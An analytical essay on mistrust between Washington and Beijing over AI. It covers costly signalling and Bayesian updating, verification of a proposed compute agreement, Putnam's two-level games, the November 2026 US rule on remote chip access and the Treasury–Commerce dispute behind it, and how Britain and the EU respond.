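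Some mistrust, however, is well founded. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who has modelled trust between states, found that two states that want only security can spiral into rivalry, but that spirals are much more likely when at least one of them has expansionist aims. He thinks at least one side had such aims at the start of the Cold War. If he is right, growing hostility between Washington and Beijing is some evidence of bad intentions on at least one side, and better communication may not fix it.

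### How signals change beliefs

A government can earn confidence by doing something that an untrustworthy government probably wouldn't do. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that this can work between trustworthy states only if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Kydd later applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took unilateral steps to disengage from Europe that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans.

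Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change someone's mind. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington is trustworthy. Washington then does something that 90 percent of trustworthy governments would do, but only 30 percent of untrustworthy ones. Beijing's estimate should rise to about 82 percent (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12)). If Washington instead makes a statement that 90 percent of trustworthy governments and 85 percent of untrustworthy ones would make, the estimate should rise only to about 61 percent (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.34)). It would take 18 such statements to pass 80 percent if each counted as fresh evidence, and more in practice, because later statements would add less new evidence.

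The costly act raises Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is trustworthy to 82 percent, just past the 0.8 threshold in the assurance game, but this may not be enough for Beijing to cooperate. Even a trustworthy Washington might hold back one time in ten because it doubts Beijing. The chance that Washington cooperates would then be about 74 percent, which is below the threshold. Mistrust can therefore persist even when both governments want safety and think rather well of each other.

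If Washington declined to send the costly signal, Beijing's estimate should fall from 60 to about 18 percent (0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28)). A refusal, like a missed alert on the incident channel, can look like guilt even when the reason is bureaucratic. Anyone who publicises ideas for such gestures should worry about this.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides costly signals on AI into four kinds. *Demonstrating Restraint* later examined whether they could reassure a rival in the extreme case where only the United States has AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival.

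| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples for AI | Weakness in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, testing facilities | An aggressive state would also pay |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does later | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | An aggressive state would also pay |
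| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Models that are easier to interpret | The cost may be tiny compared with the gain from cheating |

An aggressive state benefits more than a restrained one from being left alone until it is dominant, so it will readily make any fixed sacrifice to look harmless. If 90 percent of each type would make the sacrifice, Beijing's estimate of which type it faces stays at 60 percent when it sees the sacrifice made.

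A signal of a government's intentions can also go out of date, because the state may later become powerful enough not to care about its reputation, or its leaders may change. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that governments could put assets in escrow, which a state would lose if it broke its commitment, but accepts that this is far from normal policy. A state puts much less at stake when it gives private diplomatic assurances, but repeating them does provide some evidence that its intentions have not changed. This is a modest reason to hold regular meetings even when each one seems to achieve little.

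Most of the recent signals on AI have been weak by this standard. Neither government gave up much by agreeing to set up the incident channel. A government that used it to report an embarrassing accident at home would send a far stronger signal.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and assessing the safety of AI services impose real costs on its companies. But a government that mainly wanted to control online speech might well adopt the same rules, so they are weak evidence of how China would behave towards other countries. They are better evidence that Chinese regulators can make companies comply, which they would need to do under any agreement.

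American chip policy is just as hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues treat Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, as a sign that the US has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. The decision could also reflect Nvidia's commercial interest in selling chips. The Commerce Department's new restrictions in November would have led many Chinese observers to discount any reassurance they took from the earlier sales.

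Some signals are accidental. CSET warns that companies may see the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that American messages about "democratic AI" could expose the US to charges of hypocrisy. Such messages might reassure an ally, but a Chinese official could easily interpret them as naming the opponent the technology is meant to defeat.

### What each side holds against the other

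Some in the West worry that China uses cooperation to acquire technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, a case study of civil nuclear cooperation, attributes much of the growth of China's nuclear industry to the systematic acquisition of foreign technology. It also argues that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety, and that regulators could not keep up. This second charge matters for AI safety because a government with overstretched regulators can break a promise it made sincerely, and from abroad that looks much like bad faith. But the case study is about reactors, and it was written by a critic arguing for a competitive strategy.

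Western sceptics also doubt that Chinese companies can speak independently of the state. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax, as well as from state media and government-linked institutes. They jointly call for a UN-centred system and a "community with a shared future for humankind", a favourite phrase of the Chinese government. An outsider cannot tell which of the companies believe in these proposals and which are endorsing them out of politeness.

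Chinese analysts make a similar assumption about American companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research that found Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to the power of the US state. The Pentagon has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards of up to $200 million each, which will not have weakened that impression. The cases are not equivalent, because American companies can refuse their government more openly than Chinese companies can. But an American researcher who says her laboratory is private is unlikely to convince Chinese analysts by that alone that it is independent of the state.

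Some in the West also suspect that China talks about safety to buy time. The country that is behind gains more from a delay, so it has a reason to encourage one whether or not it cares about safety. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the downsides of a pause. With a lead that short, a few rounds of inconclusive talks could matter if American developers slowed down while waiting for them, but there is little sign that they have. The suspicion is therefore a stronger reason to oppose a one-sided pause than to oppose talks.

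Chinese doubts focus on chips. The World Internet Conference report complains that "some countries" seek strategic advantage through export controls and technological blockades. It says this zero-sum thinking makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. It doesn't name the US in that passage, but it does cite a Brookings article criticising US chip rules. Elsewhere it credits the US standards agency with useful work on risk management, so it doesn't dismiss all American safety work.

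The timing of the November restrictions, just before the Shenzhen meeting, fits this complaint. A Chinese official could reasonably have wondered what Beijing would get in return for restraint. The restrictions could also have been ready for weeks and come out on the Commerce Department's own schedule. Chinese officials would have had to guess whether the timing was deliberate, because only the US side knew.

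The other Chinese worry is that safety rules are a form of containment, and it has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the US presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make US dominance permanent. They warn that a rival is unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. In their account, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could badly hurt the other.

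A freeze on advanced AI could worry officials in Washington and Beijing for opposite reasons. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would mean giving up the American lead. An official in Beijing could see the same freeze as a rule that stops China just before it catches up.

### Is the race to superintelligence an American invention?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors may believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat.

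Plenty of evidence supports the American half of this claim. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most mental tasks at least as well as skilled people. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government treats regulation as a gift to China. They compare this with earlier cases in which foreign threats were exaggerated by groups with inside information and something to gain.

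The Chinese half of the claim is harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But a government might hide that it was racing, so China's public behaviour is only moderate evidence that it isn't. They also cite a contrary source, an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that some actors outside the US are interested in building AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks.

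The race story could also be correct even if it came from American companies with a financial interest in it. Perhaps the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that American planners need to know what China could do within a few years, whatever it is trying to do now. Chinese companies could get close to superintelligence by competing for ordinary customers, even if no one in the government had decided to race.

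Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-led the World Internet Conference report with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This has no bearing on the accuracy of his evidence about American lobbying, but a critic could use it to dismiss him.

There is strong evidence that Americans have promoted the story of a two-sided race, but weaker evidence that China is not taking part. The story can also come true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. In the assurance game, a loud American commitment to winning lowers Beijing's estimate of p, and Beijing's response then lowers Washington's.

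### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys of AI researchers show widespread concern about the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 leading experts. In it, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Scher and colleagues report that 38 percent in the same survey gave at least a 10 percent chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Respondents to that question were asked to assume that someone had first built AI that can outperform people at all tasks, so their answers do not predict that this will happen.

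These answers suggest that many researchers would put a low value on P, the outcome in which neither side is careful. They do not help estimate p, because a researcher in Beijing or San Francisco could be terrified of superintelligence and still expect the other government to break any agreement about it. Researchers also do not set their governments' policy, and opinions from 2023 are old in this field.

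Mistrust depends partly on whether the public would hold leaders to a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that the political consequences of breaking a promise can make an assurance credible. But *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that American voters would probably not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the US seemed to benefit. A more useful poll would ask people in both countries, in the same words, whether the other government would keep an agreement on AI and whether their own should keep it if the other side cheated.

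### Does trust have to come first?

Some people think China and the US must build trust before they can agree on anything serious, while others think good enough verification makes trust unnecessary. The game seems to support the second view, since raising S from −3 to 0 persuaded a government that was only 60 percent confident.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement for governments that do not trust each other. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and each government could also use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other.

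The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is a serious attempt to do without trust, and it shows how much intrusion that would take. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why a less intrusive version might not reassure anyone. An inspecting country would have to establish both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no dangerous ones it doesn't know about. Even a system that passes inspection could change the next day, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of its safety training.

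The game can also include a loss, c, that a government incurs by letting inspectors in whenever it cooperates. If verification has raised S to 0 apart from this loss, the threshold becomes (1 + c) / 2. A government that is 60 percent confident will then cooperate only if c is 0.2 or less. If c is 1, it would have to be certain that the other side will cooperate. Verification can therefore replace trust only when governments lose little by being inspected, which is not currently the case for frontier AI.

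Jeffrey Ding studied cases in which the US cooperated, or failed to cooperate, on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and with China. According to Hatz's summary, he found that the complexity of the technology and the level of mutual trust both mattered. Sharing information about the more complex safety and security technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive.

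Ding draws lessons from this for proposals such as "Permissive Action Links for AI". Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A country can recommend such locks to a rival without revealing much, but helping the rival fit them might mean learning how its weapons work, which the rival would want to prevent. An AI equivalent could raise the same problem if installing a safeguard required access to the model.

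Two sides can share something simple without first trusting each other, but they still need trust when verification exposes secrets. Ding's cases are few, though, and concern weapons that governments controlled, whereas much of the relevant knowledge about AI belongs to companies and some of it is already public.

The knowledge gap between the US and China is much smaller in AI than it was in nuclear science when the two countries began cooperating. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when nuclear cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s, the US led in every area and China was a latecomer eager to learn. In AI, China has more to offer in return, which makes a fair exchange easier to arrange, but with a smaller gap, a leak in either direction could also matter more.

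Nuclear cooperation also suggests that a working relationship can survive a period in which officials would not have agreed to start one. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other threats. But experts from both countries met at the centre for two days in July 2026, in a dialogue that has run since 2018. They exchanged views rather than technology, so the meeting is weak evidence about harder kinds of cooperation.

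The workshop organisers could use Ding's distinction to choose exercises. Participants could compare written methods for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or run both sides' tests on a model that anyone can download. Neither exercise would require much trust. If the Americans proposed testing an unreleased Chinese model, they would be asking for access that Ding found requires high trust. A refusal would be little evidence of whether their Chinese colleagues care about safety, because most American laboratories would refuse the same request.

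## Why Western governments' responses are hard to predict

The US position on AI contact with China comes from the president, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the security agencies and Congress, who often want different things. Britain and the EU also have internal disputes, and they have to guess what Washington will do. The assurance game leaves out these internal disagreements because it treats a government as one player with one set of preferences.

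### Who makes the American position

The first reason is Trump's personal dealings with Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two men's relationship now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump and Xi can meet up to four times in a year, and Trump can settle in one meeting what officials have failed to settle in months, but he can also lose interest. The Straits Times reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

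The Treasury leads the dialogue, apparently because of Bessent's standing with Trump and his role in the trade talks, so the president could presumably hand the subject to someone else. The Treasury can put AI on an agenda or leave it off, but it does not run the chip controls, which Beijing most wants to discuss.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues export rules and keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive sensitive US technology. Curi and Caputo (2026) explain in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that several departments share the decision to list a company. Commerce leads a committee that includes State, Defense and Energy, and consults the Treasury "when appropriate". In practice, Commerce can block a listing by doing nothing. When officials from other departments repeatedly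 warned Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler about one company, he reportedly told them the decision was up to his boss, Howard Lutnick.

The security agencies mostly influence policy by warning people. In May 2026, before a trip to China, Lutnick received an intelligence memo overseen by Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser. According to Curi and Caputo, White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce to act on the same company since the autumn of 2025. Commerce did not act for about a year, so the agencies' warnings evidently do not bind other departments.

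Congress acts more slowly than the president, but its decisions can outlast a presidency. It can call witnesses, demand documents, withhold money and pass laws. In 2011, for example, it barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special authorisation, and the restriction has remained in force through several changes of government. A similar condition on AI funding could end official exchanges on AI testing even if the American and Chinese presidents both wanted them.

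| | How it can help AI contact with China | How it can block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| President | Agrees on talks with Xi in person | Cancels a meeting, changes his mind, reassigns the subject |
| Treasury | Puts AI on the agenda of trade talks | Leaves it off, or backs new restrictions |
| Commerce | Grants licences, delays new controls | Issues a rule or blacklists a company |
| Security agencies | Approve what officials may share | Object, or circulate a damaging assessment |
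| Congress | Mostly by not interfering | Investigates, cuts off money, passes a law |

Each of the five can do more to stop contact than to start it. The list is longer for someone outside government, because an agency with no view on a project this month may form one after a newspaper story.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He argued that leaders negotiate with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, departments and interest groups whose consent they need at home. A move that makes sense in one negotiation can be disastrous in the other.

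Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Support at home can mean winning a vote, or it can mean that the departments responsible for carrying out an agreement do so.

Suppose officials could rate every possible exchange of AI testing methods from 0 (the governments share nothing) to 10 (they share everything). Beijing won't take part below 4, because it would learn too little. In Washington, the Treasury would accept anything up to 7, the security agencies up to 6 and Congress up to 5. If any of them can stop the exchange, the American win-set (the range of deals Washington could approve) runs from 0 to 5, and the two governments can agree on something between 4 and 5. Then Congress lowers its limit to 3 after a scandal about Chinese espionage. The overlap disappears even though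 no negotiator has changed their mind, and someone who had followed only the talks would not understand why.

Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so and one that fails to deliver because people at home won't cooperate, which he called involuntary defection. The other side often can't tell which has happened. If the Commerce Department blocked the software for an exchange that the Treasury had promised, officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the Treasury had never intended to keep its promise.

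A negotiator with a small win-set may get better terms by truthfully saying that Congress would never accept more. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate the domestic opposition it faces, so a Chinese official who hears that the Commerce Department objects has to decide whether to believe it.

Pressure from abroad can also help one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and they would probably have lost the domestic argument without that pressure. Officials in Washington who want American developers to test models more carefully could similarly use a Chinese commitment to strengthen their case.

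Putnam's theory fits Washington in 2026 imperfectly because it assumes, for simplicity, that a single chief negotiator links the domestic and international negotiations. Bessent has been negotiating with Beijing about AI while publicly arguing with a cabinet colleague about chips, and he has taken a harder line than that colleague on some of those chips.

### November 2026

The events of November are easiest to follow by date.

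- On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Bessent reportedly confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. He wanted to know why Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.
- On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the US wanted to "de-risk", not "decouple", and described plans for the AI dialogue.
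- On 13 November, a day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, Bessent blamed Commerce on television.
- On 16 November Commerce released new limits on chips and on rented computing power.
- On 17 November two Chinese ministries protested.
- On 19 November the limits took effect, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
- On 20 November Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions.
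- On 23 November Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed, according to Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*.

American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a company in Shanghai could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, closed this gap. It requires suppliers to get a licence before they send such chips to any data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

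The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Based on Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the total covers data centres linked to work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them.

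Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file reports.

The rule also has gaps. According to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026), Chinese companies can still rent chips in US data centres. They can also use foreign data centres for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. The Commerce Department will judge applications from data centres case by case, so nobody can tell from the text how strict the rule will be. Depending on their attitude, officials could approve or refuse nearly all applications.

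### Treasury against Commerce

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury may have wanted credit for the rule, or Commerce may have wanted to avoid being blamed for it.

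The dispute behind that sentence was mainly about Megaspeed. Bessent said that the Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to blacklist the company, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*). Sources told Curi and Caputo that Lutnick had resisted because he worried about escalating the trade war. Curi and Caputo also found that Commerce had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year.

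The evidence for these differences varies in quality. The account of the Situation Room confrontation comes from anonymous sources, and a Commerce spokesperson called it false. Bessent's complaint, however, is on the record. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) called it "an unusually public rebuke". The announcement of the rule is harder to dismiss than either, because a department does not normally say publicly that others wrote its regulations.

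Even Trump's instructions were unclear from outside. In Catalini and Rugaber's report, Bessent says Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later, in an interview carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said China could buy the more advanced H200 with a licence. Trump had allowed H200 sales in December 2025. Bessent may just have named the wrong chip, but such a mistake by the Treasury secretary on television would still make it harder for a Chinese analyst to work out the American limit.

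In the same interview Bessent played down the split, saying that administration officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". That could be true, but officials who accept the same instruction can still disagree about whether a particular company is violating it. Bessent had also largely won by then. The rule was in force, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed three days after the interview. The split clearly affected the timing of American policy, and for about a year it probably affected the content as well.

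Chinese officials had to guess why the rule came out just before the summit. The authorship line makes it unlikely that Commerce was just following its own schedule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which suggests that Washington was responding to critics at home. But the rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, and Morrison Foerster said the industry had generally expected some of the changes. Officials are unlikely to have drafted all of it in the week after the scandal broke, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

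The Treasury led the talks and directed the restrictions in the same week. People who work on AI with China could not have predicted both decisions by classing departments as for or against engagement. Bessent saw no contradiction, and said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

### Trade can open the door and close it

Issue linkage means making progress on one subject depend on another. In the September trade round, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI at a single meeting, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Neither government had to set up separate AI talks or justify a meeting on AI safety alone. In his November speech, Bessent mentioned the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products.

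In Putnam's terms, linkage can create an overlap where there was none. For example, a tariff cut might persuade Beijing to accept an exchange of testing methods at 3 on the scale, which it would otherwise reject. But once the issues are linked, a dispute over soybeans can also damage talks about loss of control.

This had nearly happened with chips a year earlier, when a technical rule about corporate ownership came close to wrecking US–China relations within six weeks. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. When Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of that month, both sides suspended most of these measures.

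The truce that followed included what Stan calls an unwritten bargain, in which Washington holds back new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. This may explain why Commerce went so long without blacklisting anyone. It also explains why Beijing objected to the November rule as a breach of faith as well as a burden. The foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Washington had its own complaint, and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had urged He to take "concrete actions" on farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026).

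An unwritten bargain is easy to break by accident because each side remembers it differently. China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to end on 27 November, so Beijing could retaliate without an announcement by letting the suspension expire. Its first response was more measured. The commerce ministry asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures only if the US were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders still met two days later.

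Linking AI talks to trade talks may be worth the risks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a stand-alone AI session has a 40 percent chance of taking place, while a session attached to trade talks has a 70 percent chance if those talks go well and a 5 percent chance if they break down. If the trade talks have an 80 percent chance of going well, the attached session has a 57 percent chance overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05), so attaching it helps on average. But after a breakdown, when the two countries might most need to talk about an AI incident, the chance is 5 percent instead of 40.

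That is a reason to treat different kinds of contact differently. A dialogue for exchanging views can be tied to the trade talks and can continue after a missed session. The incident channel should keep working whatever happens to tariffs, but neither government has publicly promised that it will.

### Britain

British politicians have disagreed about whether to talk to China about AI. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. The timing was poor because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

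Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day a smaller group of governments, not including China, backed a plan for testing models before release. Britain had included China in the general statement but kept it out of the practical work. This was a reasonable compromise at home, since Sunak could point to either the invitation or the exclusion depending on his audience, but it may have impressed the Chinese government less.

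Fifteen months later, the signatories had changed. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. China, France and the EU signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In his Paris speech, US Vice President JD Vance attacked heavy regulation and warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

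Countries at the Paris summit divided mostly over regulation and the wording of the declaration, rather than into China and the West. Signing did not necessarily show enthusiasm for safety, since critics complained that the declaration said too little about it. Britain's refusal to sign is weak evidence that it simply follows Washington, because Britain gave its own reasons and some safety advocates shared them. Within days, though, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that national security had become a higher priority.

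Observers now have to infer British policy on AI contact with China from more general commitments. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to cooperate where Britain can, compete where it needs to and challenge where it must. In January 2026, Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing since 2018. The manifesto's wording leaves officials free to welcome a workshop on model testing under "cooperate" or discourage it under "challenge". Their response may depend on whether the invitation reaches the science department, the Foreign Office or the security services.

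### The European Union

Since 2019 the EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival at the same time, and AI falls under all three. In September 2023 European Commission and Chinese officials discussed AI in a digital dialogue in Beijing. A month later the Commission named AI as one of four critical technologies for urgent risk assessment.

Unlike the US and Britain, the EU has a detailed AI law that Chinese companies must obey if they want to sell in Europe. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative inside it. A Chinese developer can ask the Commission's AI Office about safety documentation, and the AI Office can put questions to the developer, without waiting for a summit. But regulators and companies do not exchange views as equals. No Chinese company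 was on the first list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models.

National governments make Europe's response harder to predict because they run their own security services and decide on most export licences. In 2023 the Dutch government, under American pressure, began requiring export licences for some advanced chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, while other member states left it available. A researcher who wants to know how Europe will respond to a project with a Chinese university may therefore need several answers, and her own government's could matter more than the EU's.

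### How much room Europe has

When Washington hardens its policy, Britain and the EU quickly lose freedom to set their own on anything that uses American technology. The November rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so it covers one in Dublin or Frankfurt that serves Chinese customers above the threshold. European companies have to comply even though their ministers did not vote for the rule. It also lists measures Washington may take against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

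The rule's licence requirement doesn't stop a British university from discussing published testing methods with a Chinese one. The constraint in Britain is mainly political. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on American developers for early access to many of the models it tests, and it works closely with its US counterpart. Its managers would have to think hard before joining even a lawful project that worried those developers or its counterpart.

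The rule could also make a neutral venue look less neutral. Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore for dialogues like the hypothetical workshop on testing AI models. The US government now officially regards Singapore, but not Switzerland, as a diversion risk for chips. That has no legal bearing on a two-day workshop, but the organisers should expect a hostile reporter to mention it.

When Washington softens toward Beijing, European governments gain some political cover. After September 2026, a British minister could defend talks with Chinese experts by pointing out that Trump had agreed to an AI dialogue with China. But a softer American position also makes Europe less necessary as a go-between. The incident channel links only Washington and Beijing, so if a Chinese model caused trouble in a Belgian hospital, Belgium would need another way to find out.

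It is also unclear how long any softening in American policy will last. A European project that takes nine months to approve could start under one American policy and hold its first meeting under another. The safer projects for European hosts are probably those they would still defend after American policy changed, such as joint work on published tests or an explanation of how the AI Act applies to Chinese developers.

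### Which signs have been useful

The previous two years offer a handful of cases in which an observer could have seen something before American policy changed.

| Visible beforehand | What followed | Was it a useful sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system, in January 2025 | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 and never enforced it | No |
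| Bessent warned about China and AI in June and early September 2026 | The leaders agreed on an AI dialogue on 25 September | No |
| Bessent and He discussed AI on 20 September 2026 | The same agreement, five days later | Yes, at short notice |
| Commerce blacklisted nobody for over a year | New chip limits, then a new listing, in November 2026 | No |
| Bessent said the US wanted to "de-risk", not "decouple" | New chip limits six days later | No |
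| Republicans and Democrats demanded answers about chip sales | New chip limits within a week | Yes, for direction |
| Four departments wanted to blacklist Megaspeed | Commerce did so months later | Yes for direction, no for timing |

Bessent's speeches were as poor a guide to US policy as Trump's September rhetoric. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. The agreement came 16 days later. In November he gave a much friendlier speech just before the tightening. Harsh rhetoric may even help a negotiator reach an agreement, by protecting them from accusations of weakness at home.

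Written rules have been more informative than speeches, but they can also be withdrawn. Commerce rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, after a change of president and before enforcement began, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Anyone who planned around the January text would have wasted four months. Morrison Foerster describes export controls on chips since October 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts". The limits have tightened over the long term, but their direction over any six months has been almost impossible to predict.

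The more useful signs were actions that took effort or were hard to reverse. Senior officials had put AI on the agenda of a preparatory meeting. The Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had called for the commerce secretary to testify. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, ten months before the Commerce Department issued a rule that did much the same.

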